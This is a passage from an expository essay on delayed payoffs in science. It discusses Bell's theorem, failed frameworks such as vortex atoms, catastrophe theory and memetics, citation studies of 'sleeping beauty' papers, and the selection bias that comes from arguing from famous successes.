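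So Einstein's preferred answer was wrong, at least in the form he would have liked. The tests did not quite prove Bohr right, because Bohm's theory passes all of them too, though it requires influences that act instantly at a distance.

### What people do with Bell's theorem

In 1991 Artur Ekert, then a student at Oxford, saw that the sentence Einstein and his co-authors had written about reality also described eavesdropping. If a spy can predict a photon's result with certainty without disturbing it, the photon already has a fixed value, and if the photons have fixed values, $S$ can't be more than 2.

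Two people can use Bell's inequality to share a secret key. A source sends them pairs of photons, and each of them chooses filter angles at random. Afterwards they announce the angles publicly. When the angles were the same, their results match, and they keep these secret as the key. They use the pairs measured at different angles to calculate $S$. If $S$ is close to 2.83, nobody can have known the key in advance, and if it is 2 or less, they throw the key away.

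Quantum cryptography began before Ekert. In 1984, Charles Bennett and Gilles Brassard published a method that sends single photons and relies on measurement generally disturbing a quantum state. It needs neither entangled pairs nor Bell's theorem. In 1992, with David Mermin, they showed that even a scheme that uses entangled pairs, like Ekert's, can be secure without the Bell test. Most commercial systems descend from the 1984 method, and the market remains small. The US National Security Agency advises against using quantum cryptography for national security systems and prefers new mathematical codes that run on ordinary equipment.

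Bell's theorem becomes essential when users don't trust their equipment. With the 1984 method, a dishonest manufacturer could sell devices that leak the key. A high enough $S$ guarantees that the results are unpredictable however the devices work inside, provided they can't secretly send the results out. In 2010 researchers used this to certify 42 random bits, which took about a month. In 2022 an Oxford group made a secret key of 95,628 bits in about eight hours, using ions two metres apart. No other known principle gives this kind of guarantee, but nobody yet depends on it for everyday security.

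The indirect effects of Bell's work may be larger. In the early 1980s, a proposal for sending messages faster than light with Bell's photon pairs led William Wootters, Wojciech Zurek and Dennis Dieks to prove that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. That theorem is now basic to quantum cryptography and to correcting errors in quantum computers. Feynman used an argument very like Bell's, without naming him, in the 1981 talk that helped start quantum computing. He used it to show that ordinary computers can't imitate quantum systems in the obvious way.

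### How long each waited, and for what

Turing's paper immediately solved the problem it was written for, but around twenty years passed before enough programmers wanted a theory. The first computers came sooner, after nine to twelve years, but their builders were waiting for memory and would very probably have built much the same machines without him. Without the paper, logic would also have lost very little, given what Church and Post published in the same year, but other people would have had to put together computer science's particularly convenient model from less readable work.

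The delay before Bell's theorem was slightly longer than the delay between the theorem and Ekert's application of it. Between 1935 and 1964 physicists had all the mathematics they needed but no reason to think the question had an answer. A testable version came five years after the theorem, the first experimental result after eight and Ekert's application after 27. The full test took 51 years, mostly because good detectors and well-controlled pairs of particles took that long to develop. Few people were working on the problem, so without Bell the theorem might easily have arrived a decade or two later. The technology that strictly needs it is still confined to laboratories, whereas computers are everywhere even though they never strictly needed Turing's paper.

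## Dead ends: vortex atoms, catastrophe theory, memetics and early atomism

Kelvin, who helped revive Carnot's theory in the 1840s, proposed a vortex theory of atoms in 1867 that he found just as promising. More than a dozen British physicists and mathematicians worked on it, but almost all of them had given up by 1900. Catastrophe theory and memetics, both from the 1970s, also attracted able people who got much less from them than they had hoped. Greek atomism is an odder case because matter does consist of atoms, but the philosophers who first said so may have done very little to help chemists discover it.

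### Vortex atoms

A smoke ring is a tube of spinning air that closes on itself. Friction soon destroys it, but in 1858 the German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz proved that in a fluid without friction such a ring would last for ever. In January 1867 Peter Guthrie Tait showed his friend Kelvin an apparatus for making smoke rings. A month later Kelvin told the Royal Society of Edinburgh, in *On Vortex Atoms*, that Helmholtz's rings were "the only true atoms". He supposed that a frictionless fluid fills all space and that atoms are places where it spins.

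Kelvin soon found a neater way to prove Helmholtz's result. Draw a closed loop in the fluid and add up the fluid's velocity $v$ along it:

$$\Gamma = \oint v \cdot dl.$$

This total, the circulation, stays the same as the loop drifts with the fluid. A loop round the spinning tube therefore keeps its circulation for ever, so the tube can never die away. The tube also can't pass through itself, so a knotted tube keeps the same knot.

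Physicists could therefore hope to explain several properties of atoms with one fluid. Most chemists who believed in atoms thought that they were permanent and came in several dozen kinds. Kelvin could explain the permanence by the circulation and the variety by the different knots. A ring can also vibrate at definite frequencies, which might explain why each element gives off light at definite frequencies. Kelvin suggested that a sodium atom might be two linked rings, because sodium's yellow light is a close pair of frequencies. In *On Vortex Atoms*, he also expected to base a new theory of gases on how two rings affect each other in passing.

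James Clerk Maxwell praised the vortex atom theory in 1875 because its supporters had nothing to adjust. Someone who believed in hard atoms could invent a new force to explain each new phenomenon, but once a vortex atom was moving, the laws of fluids determined everything else about it.

Kragh (2002), in *The Vortex Atom*, dates the programme from 1867 to about 1898 and finds that hardly anyone outside Britain worked on it. The most ambitious contributor was J. J. Thomson (no relation to Kelvin), who at about 25 won a Cambridge prize for his work on vortex rings. He calculated that up to six vortices spaced evenly round a circle would be stable, but seven would not. He then proposed that the number of linked rings in an atom determines how many bonds it can form, so in a gas no atom should combine with more than six others. Chemists knew of no compound that exceeded this limit and only one,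 tungsten chloride, that reached it. But Thomson also had to give nitrogen and phosphorus a single bond each, which was plainly wrong.

Gravity was a bigger problem. Tait himself wrote that physicists would have to reject the theory at once if it couldn't explain gravitation. The one serious attempt to explain it, by William Hicks in Sheffield, used pulsating hollow rings and implied a second kind of matter that repels the ordinary kind. Heat was also a problem, because a vortex ring moves more slowly when it gains energy, so the atoms in Thomson's gas slowed down as the gas got hotter. Osborne Reynolds objected in 1883 that sound can't travel faster than the atoms that carry it, yet it travels faster in a hot gas. Kelvin had spent years trying to prove that a vortex ring is stable, but in about 1887 he decided that it isn't.

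These objections didn't force anyone to give up the theory, because a vortex theorist could hollow out the rings, thicken them, or replace them with spheres or spirals. In an 1896 lecture to London chemists, the Irish physicist George FitzGerald answered the objections by suggesting a different vortex, a more complicated surrounding fluid, or an effect that nobody had yet measured. Kragh concludes that the theory was almost impossible to falsify and that physicists left because it had stopped making progress, which he calls "abandonment by exhaustion". That seems right for the programme as a whole, but Reynolds's objection did refute the simple version, which was the only one definite enough to test.

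Maxwell admired the vortex atom theory because it had nothing to adjust. This was true of its equations, but mathematicians could solve them only in the simplest cases. Twenty years later, the theory's supporters could therefore adjust almost anything else, and were free to prefer whichever vortex shape had not yet failed.

Some people outside physics and mathematics also wrote about vortex atoms. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin discussed them in an 1868 essay arguing that modern physics leaves room for free will, and the Cambridge chemist Matthew Pattison Muir put J. J. Thomson's version in a textbook. Kragh mentions no invention or industrial process that came from vortex atoms, but they were very useful to researchers. Engineers still use Kelvin's theorem about circulation to explain how a wing gets its lift. J. J. Thomson adapted his stability calculations for his 1904 model of an atom made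 of electrons. Tait, who wanted to match knots with chemical elements, began listing the possible knots by the fewest times the string crosses itself in a flat drawing.

By 1899 Tait, Thomas Kirkman and Charles Little had listed all 249 knots with up to ten crossings, not counting mirror images or knots made by tying two simpler ones in a row. Their list for ten crossings had one mistake, a knot that appeared twice, which a New York lawyer, Kenneth Perko, found in the 1970s. Biologists now use knot theory to work out how enzymes cut and rejoin loops of DNA. The German mathematician Johann Listing had written about knots in 1847, so the subject would probably have developed without Kelvin, though perhaps some decades later.

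### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom studied sudden changes that have gradual causes. If the ground under a ball lying in a hollow slowly changes shape, the ball's resting place usually shifts slowly too. But if the hollow flattens out, the ball rolls off to another one. Thom called such jumps catastrophes. In a book published in 1972, he classified them for systems that settle where some quantity, called the potential, is at a minimum. If no more than four factors control the potential, the jumps come in only seven basic types.

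The most popular type, the cusp, has two controls, $a$ and $b$. Its potential is

$$V(x) = \tfrac14 x^4 - \tfrac12 a x^2 - b x,$$

and the possible resting places are the points where the slope is zero:

$$x^3 - a x - b = 0.$$

In his 1976 *Scientific American* article *Catastrophe Theory*, the British mathematician Christopher Zeeman applied the theory to an angry dog. Here $x$ stands for the dog's behaviour, from fleeing (negative) to attacking (positive). Roughly, $b$ measures how far the dog's rage exceeds its fear, and $a$ measures how strong the two are together. While $a$ is negative, the equation has only one solution, and the dog's behaviour changes smoothly.

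When $a = 3$, the dog is thoroughly worked up. At $b = 3$, rage dominates and the only solution is $x \approx 2.1$, so the dog attacks. As it is gradually frightened, $b$ falls. The dog goes on threatening until $b = -2$, when its resting place reaches $x = 1$ and the hollow disappears. The dog then jumps to $x = -2$ and runs away. Bringing $b$ back to zero won't make it attack again, because it stays in the lower hollow until $b = 2$. At any value between −2 and 2, the dog may threaten or retreat, depending on what has just happened to it. For other values of $a$, the edges of this region lie where $4a^3 = 27b^2$, a curve whose sharp point gives the cusp its name.

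Zeeman hoped that catastrophe theory would give the "inexact" sciences a mathematical language. He and others used the cusp to model stock-market crashes, prison riots and the outbreak of wars. The theory appealed to them because Thom's theorem seemed to make the detailed equations unnecessary. Nobody knows the equations for a dog's behaviour or a stock market, but if the system minimises some quantity and has only two controls, its jumps should look like folds or cusps whatever the equations are.

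Raphael Zahler and Hector Sussmann attacked these applications in *Nature* in 1977. In *A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (1978), they examined a model of war that Zeeman had helped to write and argued that it merely restates the fact that discontinuities exist. The dog model has the same weakness. Zeeman chose a surface with two sheets because he already knew that an angry and frightened dog will either attack or flee.

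The numbers in the example also can't be used to predict when a real dog will bolt. Thom's theorem applies only near the point of the cusp, and it allows $x$, $a$ and $b$ to be stretched smoothly in any way. Nobody knows how to convert a flattened ear into units of fear, and there is little reason to think that a dog minimises a potential at all.

Zeeman drew some conclusions that an observer could check. A fish fleeing from a larger one should turn to defend its nest only when it is quite close to home, while the same fish chasing an intruder away should go further out before it gives up. Anyone who assumes that fish are slow to switch between attack and retreat can make this prediction without topology.

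Thom's defence was that prediction had never been the purpose of catastrophe theory. He valued it as a way to understand how forms arise and why they last. In his 1972 book he wrote that Descartes had explained everything with his vortices and calculated nothing, while Newton had calculated everything and explained nothing. He later titled a book of interviews *Prédire n'est pas expliquer* ("To predict is not to explain"). An explanation can be worth having before it improves any prediction, as Copernicus's was. But Copernicus's explanation also fixed the distances of the planets, and Zeeman's dog model produced no comparable result.

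Catastrophe theory works well where scientists know the potential. Light follows paths for which the travel time is stationary, so the bright lines on the floor of a swimming pool must be folds and cusps. The physicist Michael Berry and others worked out how bright these lines should be. If the wavelength falls to an eighth of its original value, the peak brightness doubles at a fold and rises about 2.8 times at a cusp. Engineers have also used the theory to study how structures buckle.

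Catastrophe theory's reputation collapsed in economics. Rosser (2003), in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics*, found that hardly any paper in a leading economics journal had mentioned it in the previous ten years, and that one recent author had used it without naming it. Rosser thinks economists overreacted, and points out that mathematicians never lost as much respect for the theory, partly because they had never been so excited about it. He notes that most applications in economics used only the fold and the cusp, which Hassler Whitney had described in 1955. Ecologists who study the sudden collapse of lakes and fisheries draw the same folded curves today, but usually speak of tipping points. Most of what people still use outside optics could therefore have come from Whitney and from the older theory of how equilibria split and vanish.

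### Memetics

In the last chapter of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins proposed that tunes, catchphrases and beliefs, which he called memes, evolve by natural selection. Natural selection needs only copying, variation and competition, not DNA. People copy ideas from one another, change them, and have limited attention and memory, so some ideas will spread at the expense of others.

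Memetics appealed to its supporters because it suggested that a meme might spread just by being good at spreading, even if it does its carriers no good. For example, a belief in celibacy can last for centuries if priests teach it, although a gene for celibacy should die out. In *Memetics does provide a useful way*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore describes humans as products of two replicators, the gene and the meme, and compares language, music and technology to parasites that have often become helpful. Supporters hoped memetics would become a science of culture as general as Darwin's science of life.

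The *Journal of Memetics* opened in 1997 and closed in 2005 because it received too few good submissions. Chvaja (2020), in *Why Did Memetics Fail?*, counts 41 original studies in that time. Edmonds (2002), one of the journal's editors, warned in *Three Challenges for the Survival of Memetics* that memetics would be "selected out" if it did not soon become more than a conceptual framework. He added that many successful paradigms had started as frameworks, but many more frameworks had faded away.

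In the final issue, Edmonds argued that the analogy with genes had not helped anyone explain or predict more than they could without it. He did not object to studying culture with evolutionary models, but he thought the narrower project of treating culture as made of gene-like units had failed. He complained that most of that work only redescribed things people already knew. New Savanna's *Memetics is Dead but What's the Study of Cultural Evolution Otherwise About?* (2015) quotes his distinction between the two at length.

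In a passage that New Savanna (2015) reprints, Dawkins asks why the idea of God has survived so well, and answers that it has great psychological appeal. He may be right, but someone who had never heard of memes could give the same answer, and a psychologist would still have to find out what the appeal consists of.

Researchers who used a rival approach did better. The year Dawkins published his book, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson began to model culture and genes as two systems of inheritance that affect each other. They asked when copying other people works better than learning for oneself, and whom it is best to copy. Others then tested the answers. In one experiment, participants copied whoever was most successful, and when everyone was equally successful they copied the most common choice. The approach also explains why the ability to digest milk in adulthood became common among peoples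 who had long kept cattle.

Meanwhile, memeticists argued about what a meme is. Robert Aunger thought it was an electrical state of neurons, while William Benzon thought pots, knives and written words were memes, but not the ideas behind them. Chvaja traces this dispute to Dawkins's earlier arguments that evolution works on genes rather than groups, which convinced his followers that culture must have a unit like the gene. That is plausible, but Chvaja measures a theory's success by how many scientists accept it. Acceptance depends partly on fashion, so the experiments and the milk are better evidence.

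Memetics still has defenders. Tim Tyler objects that the only empirical evidence in Edmonds's obituary for memetics was a single graph. Blackmore (2005), in *Why is there still no science of memes?*, said that research in several fields had confirmed some of the main predictions of memetics. Her best reply to the objection that memetics has not identified its unit is that Darwin discovered natural selection without knowing about genes.

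This answers the complaint that nobody could say what a meme is, but it doesn't answer Edmonds. Darwin used natural selection to explain facts that had puzzled naturalists, such as why islands have species resembling those of the nearest mainland. Memeticists needed similar facts that their rivals could not explain. Harmful beliefs looked like the best candidates, but Boyd and Richerson's theory allows for harmful traits too. In 2019 Blackmore herself asked whether any testable prediction would distinguish memetics from the ordinary theory of cultural evolution, and wrote that if the two were the same she might as well give up on memetics.

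### Atoms before chemistry

In the fifth century BC, Leucippus and Democritus taught that everything consists of atoms moving in empty space. The atoms were too small to see and too hard to cut. They were all made of the same stuff and differed only in shape and size. The theory was a reply to the philosopher Parmenides, who had argued that nothing can really change because something would have to come from nothing. In the atomists' view, atoms never change, and everything else changes because atoms move.

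Pierre Gassendi, Robert Boyle and others revived atomism in the seventeenth century, hoping to explain heat, colour and chemical reactions by the shapes and movements of particles. The French chemist Nicolas Lemery wrote in 1675 that acids taste sharp because their particles have spikes. Nobody could see or measure the spikes, so an atomist could always imagine a shape to suit whatever a substance did.

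The philosopher Alan Chalmers argues in *The Scientist's Atom and the Philosopher's Stone* (2009) that this tradition contributed almost nothing to the atoms of modern science. He points out that Boyle's real successes did not depend on it. Boyle showed that air has a "spring" and measured how its pressure rises as its volume shrinks. He also speculated that particles of air might be like tiny coils of wool, but his results would have been the same without that idea.

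According to Chalmers, scientists learned about atoms from nineteenth-century chemistry and physics. Early in that century, John Dalton proposed that the atoms of each element have a characteristic weight. Three grams of carbon combine with 4 grams of oxygen to form one gas and with 8 grams to form another. Dalton's proposal explains this doubling if the first gas has one oxygen atom for each carbon atom and the second has two. Democritus's followers had no reason to expect the doubling, because they had no concept of chemical elements and no way to weigh their atoms.

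Many chemists used Dalton's weights without believing in his atoms, and hardly any cared what the atoms were made of. In 1869 the London chemist Alexander Williamson, asked in effect to choose between hard particles and Kelvin's vortices, wrote, "I know nothing of it". The case for atoms became overwhelming only after 1908, when Jean Perrin measured the jostling of tiny grains in water. By then physicists knew that atoms have parts, so the name, which means "uncuttable", was wrong.

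Chalmers's critics reply that he separates philosophy from experiment too sharply. The historian William Newman describes how the German physician Daniel Sennert, early in the seventeenth century, dissolved silver in acid, passed the clear liquid through filter paper and then recovered the silver. Sennert concluded that the silver had remained in the liquid as very small particles, and Boyle learned from him. Peter Anstey and Andrew Pyle argue that Boyle's belief in particles guided his experiments by limiting the explanations he would consider. Dalton himself copied out passages in which Newton discussed atoms and showed that a gas of mutually repelling particles would obey Boyle's law.

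Sennert's experiment is good evidence that silver survives in solution. It doesn't show whether the particles are uncuttable or what shape they have, so Chalmers can fairly count it as chemistry. Newton's influence on Dalton is harder to dismiss. If nobody had ever talked about atoms, Dalton might have explained his weights in some other way, or much later. But Richter, Proust and others were already measuring the proportions in which substances combine, and whole-number ratios suggest countable units even to someone who has never read Lucretius. The philosophers probably saved chemists a few years by keeping the idea of atoms familiar. Even though atoms exist, a patron who stopped paying for speculation about their shapes in 1700 would have lost very little.

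### Four ways of failing

A frame can fail because it is wrong about the world, because it is so flexible that no result counts against it, or because it gives researchers too few problems they can solve. It can also fail because other people get the results first without it. Most of these four frames failed in more than one way.

| Frame | Wrong about the world? | Too flexible? | Short of solvable problems? | Overtaken by work that did not need it? |
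|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex atoms | Yes | Increasingly | No | Partly, by the electron |
| Catastrophe theory | Not as mathematics | In biology and social science | Not in mathematics or optics | Largely |
| Memetics | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Early atomism | Right in outline | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Chalmers is right |

A wrong theory could contribute more to later science than a right one. Carnot thought heat was a conserved fluid, yet he found the limit on the efficiency of heat engines. The vortex theory of atoms was also wrong, but work on it led to Kelvin's circulation theorem and to knot theory. The early atomists were right that matter is made of atoms, but they gave later chemists only the word "atom" and a picture of matter as tiny particles.

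Too much flexibility did more harm, and its causes varied. The vortex theorists had exact equations that they couldn't solve, and better mathematics might have exposed their mistake sooner. Lemery, Zeeman and the memeticists had no agreed way to measure a spike, a dog's fear or a meme, a problem that mathematics could not fix. Dalton avoided this problem by weighing gases instead of imagining shapes, and Berry avoided it by choosing a subject in which researchers already knew how to measure brightness and wavelength.

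## How common late payoffs are, and how long they take

Copernicus, Carnot and Bell are famous because their ideas eventually proved useful, and even the dead ends were interesting enough for historians to write about. These cases show that a seemingly useless idea can matter later, but we can't tell from them how often that happens. That would require a count that includes forgotten ideas, and no such count exists for reframings. Researchers have instead counted papers, using citations, and traced inventions back to the research behind them.

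### Papers that slept for decades

Most papers are cited most often in their first few years, but a few get almost no citations for decades and then a great many. Eugene Garfield, who created the first large citation index for science, wrote about this "delayed recognition" in 1980, and in 2004 the Dutch researcher Anthony van Raan named such papers Sleeping Beauties.

Early studies had to decide how long a paper must sleep and how many citations count as waking up. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided both decisions with a single number, the beauty coefficient. Plot a paper's citations year by year and draw a straight line from its first year to its best year. The coefficient measures how far the real record sags below that line. If $c_t$ is the number of citations in year $t$ after publication, and the peak comes in year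 $t_m$, the line is

$$\ell_t = c_0 + \frac{c_{t_m} - c_0}{t_m}\,t$$

and the coefficient is

$$B = \sum_{t=0}^{t_m} \frac{\ell_t - c_t}{\max(1, c_t)}.$$

Dividing by $c_t$ makes a shortfall count for less in years when people were already citing the paper. (The "max" is there to avoid dividing by zero.) Here is an invented paper that peaks at 30 citations in its sixth year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
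|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 30 |
| Line | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Shortfall | 0 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 18 | 15 | 0 |
| Shortfall divided by citations (or by 1) | 0 | 5 | 9 | 15 | 9 | 1.5 | 0 |

The bottom row adds up to $B$ = 39.5. Ke and colleagues date a paper's awakening to the year when its citation count is furthest from the line, which is year 4 here. A paper whose citations rise steadily to their peak scores 0, and one whose citations rise quickly and then level off scores less than 0.

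"Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science" reports $B$ for 22.4 million papers in the natural and social sciences published since 1900. The scores range continuously from −12 to 11,600. In a smaller set of physics papers, each tenfold increase in the minimum score, starting from about 22, leaves roughly 1/22 as many papers.

Ke and colleagues conclude that Sleeping Beauties are "far from exceptional", which is right if it means that no natural boundary separates them from other papers. But they are still rare, since only 1,000 papers, or one in 22,000, scored above 318. Counting them still requires choosing a threshold, as *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out.

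A paper can score high after a short wait. The invented paper would be in the top 1% after only six years. For a paper with no citations before its peak year, the formula reduces to the peak citation count multiplied by $(t_m - 1)/2$. A paper that jumps to 100 citations after 46 years therefore scores 2,250, the same as one that jumps to 500 after ten years.

The 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, which led to Bell's theorem, ranked 14th with a score of 2,258. Its awakening year by this method was 1994. Among the top fifteen papers, the delay before awakening ranged from 46 to 101 years, with a median of 67. These are the most extreme cases among 22 million papers, so they can't be used to estimate a typical delay.

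Late recognition usually comes from researchers in other fields. For about 80% of the top 1,000 papers, at least three quarters of the citations come from outside the paper's own discipline. A 1958 recipe for making graphite oxide ranks second on the list. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2007. Physicists had recently isolated graphene, a single layer of graphite, and chemists wanted a cheap way to make it in bulk.

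Two studies found that almost all neglected papers stay neglected, though the rate depends on how neglect and recovery are defined. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) examines 989,205 physics papers that nobody cited for five years. Only 52, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. The count excludes papers that recovered later. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) uses looser conditions and puts the chance at about one in 1,000 for papers with few or no citations in their first five years.

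### What citations miss

The Einstein paper's awakening is dated to 1994, when Bell's theorem was thirty years old and Ekert had already used it in cryptography. That date, based on citations, marks when the paper became popular, which was after the work that made it important. Citations can also miss the use of an idea. Statisticians had used principal component analysis, a standard way to simplify data with many variables, since the 1930s, when Harold Hotelling developed it independently of Karl Pearson. They cited Hotelling or a textbook, so Pearson's 1901 paper on the technique was counted as dormant until 2002.

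Thirteen of the top fifteen papers began to be cited heavily between 1994 and 2007. This is more likely because scientists were publishing far more papers by then and could search for old ones online, which raised the raw number of citations, than because so many old ideas became useful in the same fourteen years. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that comparing papers of different ages may be a problem.

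Citation counts also leave out ideas that people use without citing the source. Physicists write down a Hamiltonian every day without citing Hamilton, whose papers, like Carnot's book, are too old for the database anyway. Nearly all of the fifteen highest-scoring papers gave chemists, physicists or statisticians a recipe, a formula or a method of measurement rather than a reframing. Only the Einstein paper is mainly an argument about how to describe a subject.

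The largest omission is papers that failed. Of the 35.2 million papers in the database, Ke and colleagues left out the 12.8 million that nobody had ever cited. *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress* (2025), which applies the same index to papers that open up new questions, also leaves out uncited papers.

An "awakening" can be weak. *Forsaking your own* (2025) reports that Garfield's own 1980 article on delayed recognition received only 10 citations by 2004, then awoke in 2007, with 20 citations in four years. If five citations a year counts as a late success, late successes will look fairly common.

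### Tracing technologies back to research

Investigators can avoid some of these problems by starting with a working technology and asking what its inventors relied on. The US Department of Defense did this in the 1960s with Project Hindsight, to find out what it had gained from about $10 billion of research since the Second World War. Teams of specialists analyzed 20 recent weapon systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, and compared them with older systems that did the same job. They traced each new idea to the people who had first tested it and called each of these advances an "event".

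The teams found 710 events. Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson, who led the project, reported in 1967 that 91% of the events were technology and 9% were science. Only 0.3%, about two events, came from undirected science, research meant to extend knowledge rather than solve an assigned problem.

An early version of these findings caused an uproar among scientists in 1966. The National Science Foundation, which pays for undirected research, commissioned its own study from the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology. TRACES, finished in 1968, followed five innovations as far back as the 1850s: the contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, the magnetic materials called ferrites, and a laboratory technique for trapping unstable molecules. The investigators classified about 70% of the events in these histories as "non-mission" research, and found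 that this research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation. The history of ferrites runs from crystal chemistry in 1895 to computer memories in the early 1950s.

For *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science* (1976), Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps asked physicians to vote for the most important recent advances in treating the heart and lungs. They then chose 529 key articles behind the top ten, which included open-heart surgery and drugs for high blood pressure. They judged that 41% of the articles reported research that had no clinical purpose at the time.

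| Study | Starting point | How far back | Share of research with no practical aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Hindsight | 20 weapon systems | 1945 | 0.3% |
| TRACES | 5 innovations | 1850s | About 70% |
| Comroe and Dripps | 10 medical advances | No fixed limit | 41% |

The cut-off dates explain much of the difference. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering's *Project HINDSIGHT Final Report* (1969) estimates that basic research on an assigned problem took about nine years to reach a weapon, while some undirected research took 20 years or more. Teams that ignored everything before 1945 were bound to miss most of the slow cases. They knew that missile engineers used Newton's laws and Maxwell's equations, but did not count them because they considered them part of an engineer's education. Sherwin and Isenson warned that their results "do not call in question the value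 of undirected science" over 50 years or more, and it took longer than that for Hamilton's equations to be used in quantum mechanics.

Counting every event equally also hid the importance of a few, because work on the transistor counted no more than a better fuse. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering names four groups of scientific events on which many of the weapons relied: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors. Most of the research in these groups was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it knew in detail the problems engineers faced. Shannon, who worked for a telephone company's laboratory, fits that description well, but Turing in 1936 does not.

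The investigators also had to judge what to trace and how to classify it, and each study favoured the kind of research its sponsors or authors believed in. The Defense Department found that defence projects had produced nearly everything it used, while the National Science Foundation found that most of the credit belonged to research without a mission. Comroe was a physiologist who ran a research institute. None of them need have been dishonest, but the results are fragile. When Jonathan Grant, Liz Green and Barbara Mason tried to repeat the medical study in 2003, using citations to study the care of newborn babies, they put the share of basic research at between 2% and 21%.

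Hindsight is probably a good guide to what improves an existing machine within 20 years, and TRACES is better evidence that some new machines depend on much older work. But all three studies start from technologies that succeeded, so they estimate how much of the research behind a success had no practical aim, not how often such research leads to a success, which is what a funder needs to know. Even if 70% of the research behind the contraceptive pill had no practical aim, the share of all such projects that ever contributed to the pill or any other product could be one in ten or one in ten thousand.

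Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones came closer to answering the second question in *The Dual Frontier* (2017) because they started with all the patents and articles they could link, 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. They measured the shortest chain of citations between patents and articles. An article that a patent cites directly is at distance 1, an article cited by that article is at distance 2, and so on. They found that 80% of articles with at least one citation were connected to a later patent, and 61% of patents were connected to an earlier article. The typical distance was between 2 and 4.

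A chain of citations is weak evidence that an inventor needed the article at the far end, so this result is less encouraging for research with no use in sight than it looks. If every article cites 30 others, a single article cited by a patent can connect it to as many as 27,000 more within three further steps. Some of those will be background reading that nobody relied on. The distances suggest that most science reaches technology through other science, so a project with no direct application may still contribute to one.

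### How long novel papers wait

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, tracked 15 years of citations to 661,643 research articles published in 2001. This design suits a funder better because the sample includes articles that led to nothing.

An article counted as novel if its references paired two journals that no earlier article since 1980 had cited together. New pairs added more to the article's novelty score if the two journals had little in common. Each pair added $1 - s$, where $s$ was the journals' similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how often other articles had cited each of them alongside every third journal.

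For example, a 2004 article on a microscope that slices and photographs brain tissue cited 19 journals, which make 171 pairs. Nine were new, each pairing a materials science journal with a biology or neuroscience journal, and the article scored 5.79. It later became important for mapping the connections between neurons, but did not enter the most-cited 1% of biology articles until 2012.

In the 2001 sample, 89% of articles made no new pair at all. Wang and colleagues called the top 1% in each field highly novel and compared them with articles that had no new pairs, allowing for differences in field, number of references and number of authors:

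- The odds of reaching the most-cited 1% after 15 years were 57% higher.
- The odds of ending up in the least-cited tenth, as against the middle 80%, were 15% higher.
- On average, highly novel articles received 16% more citations.

Wang and colleagues found that highly novel articles were less likely than others to be among the most cited if the count stopped before the third year, but more likely from the fourth year on. Nearly all of this advantage came from citations in other fields, where their odds of being highly cited were 95% higher. In their own field they had no significant advantage even after 15 years. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals than comparable articles. A funder who judges projects by citations after two years, or who asks only experts from the same field, will therefore undervalue novel work. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues cite, reviewers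 gave lower scores to highly novel grant proposals.

The 57% increase is small in absolute terms. If an ordinary article has a 1% chance of reaching the top 1%, a highly novel one has a chance of about 1.6%. Wang and colleagues counted a new pair of journals only if someone used it again within three years. They did this to exclude meaningless combinations, but it also excludes ideas that took longer to catch on and ideas that nobody took up. Leaving out the failures makes novelty look safer than it is. New pairs of journals are also an imperfect sign of a new frame, because someone can rethink a subject completely while citing the same journals as everyone else.

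### The selection effect

None of these studies gives the proportion of unused frames that later prove decisive. People who argue from famous examples rarely mention such a proportion, and their argument is open to an objection that has four premises:

1. At any time, researchers are working on many frames that have no practical use yet.
2. Most of these frames never become useful.
3. People remember, teach and write about the ones that did, and mostly forget the others.
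4. Anyone who compiles a list of examples draws on what people remember.

If all four are true, the list will consist almost entirely of successes whether the true success rate is high or low, so it is very poor evidence about that rate. This is called a selection effect, and it applies as much to agent foundations as to any other field whose supporters cite Turing or Shannon.

The first and fourth premises are hard to dispute. The third is only partly true, since historians do study vortex atoms, but they choose failures that involved famous people or produced something that lasted. The second premise matters most and has the least direct evidence. The figures for neglected papers support it, but a paper is much smaller in scope than a frame, and a frame that able people have worked on for years may be more likely to pay off.

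Suppose there have been 10,000 reframings that were unused at first, and one in 200 later proved decisive. A writer who wants ten inspiring examples can choose from 50. If the rate were one in 20, the writer could choose from 500, but the finished list would look the same. A reader learns from the list only that at least ten of the 10,000 succeeded, so the rate is at least one in 1,000. The reader can't tell from it whether the next unused reframing has a one in 200 or a one in 20 chance of succeeding.

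Ten successes would tell us much more if someone had drawn the ten frames at random when they were new. At a success rate of one in 200, the chance that all ten would succeed is about one in $10^{23}$, so that result would be very strong evidence that the rate was far higher. The two lists could contain the same names and differ only in how they were chosen.

Comparing successful frames with failed ones could help predict which new frames will succeed, but a longer list of successes wouldn't. Suppose 80% of the frames that succeeded and 20% of those that failed had some early feature. Finding it in a new frame would multiply the odds of success by four, from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 50. Being considered useless at first is not such a feature, because people thought the same about nearly all the failures.

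### Can rare successes pay for the failures?

Someone who accepts all of this can still reply that the success rate is the wrong measure. Investors in new companies expect most to fail and make their money on a few. If developing a frame costs $5 million, 200 of them cost $1 billion, and a single success worth more than that pays for the rest. Thermodynamics and computer science are surely worth more than $1 billion.

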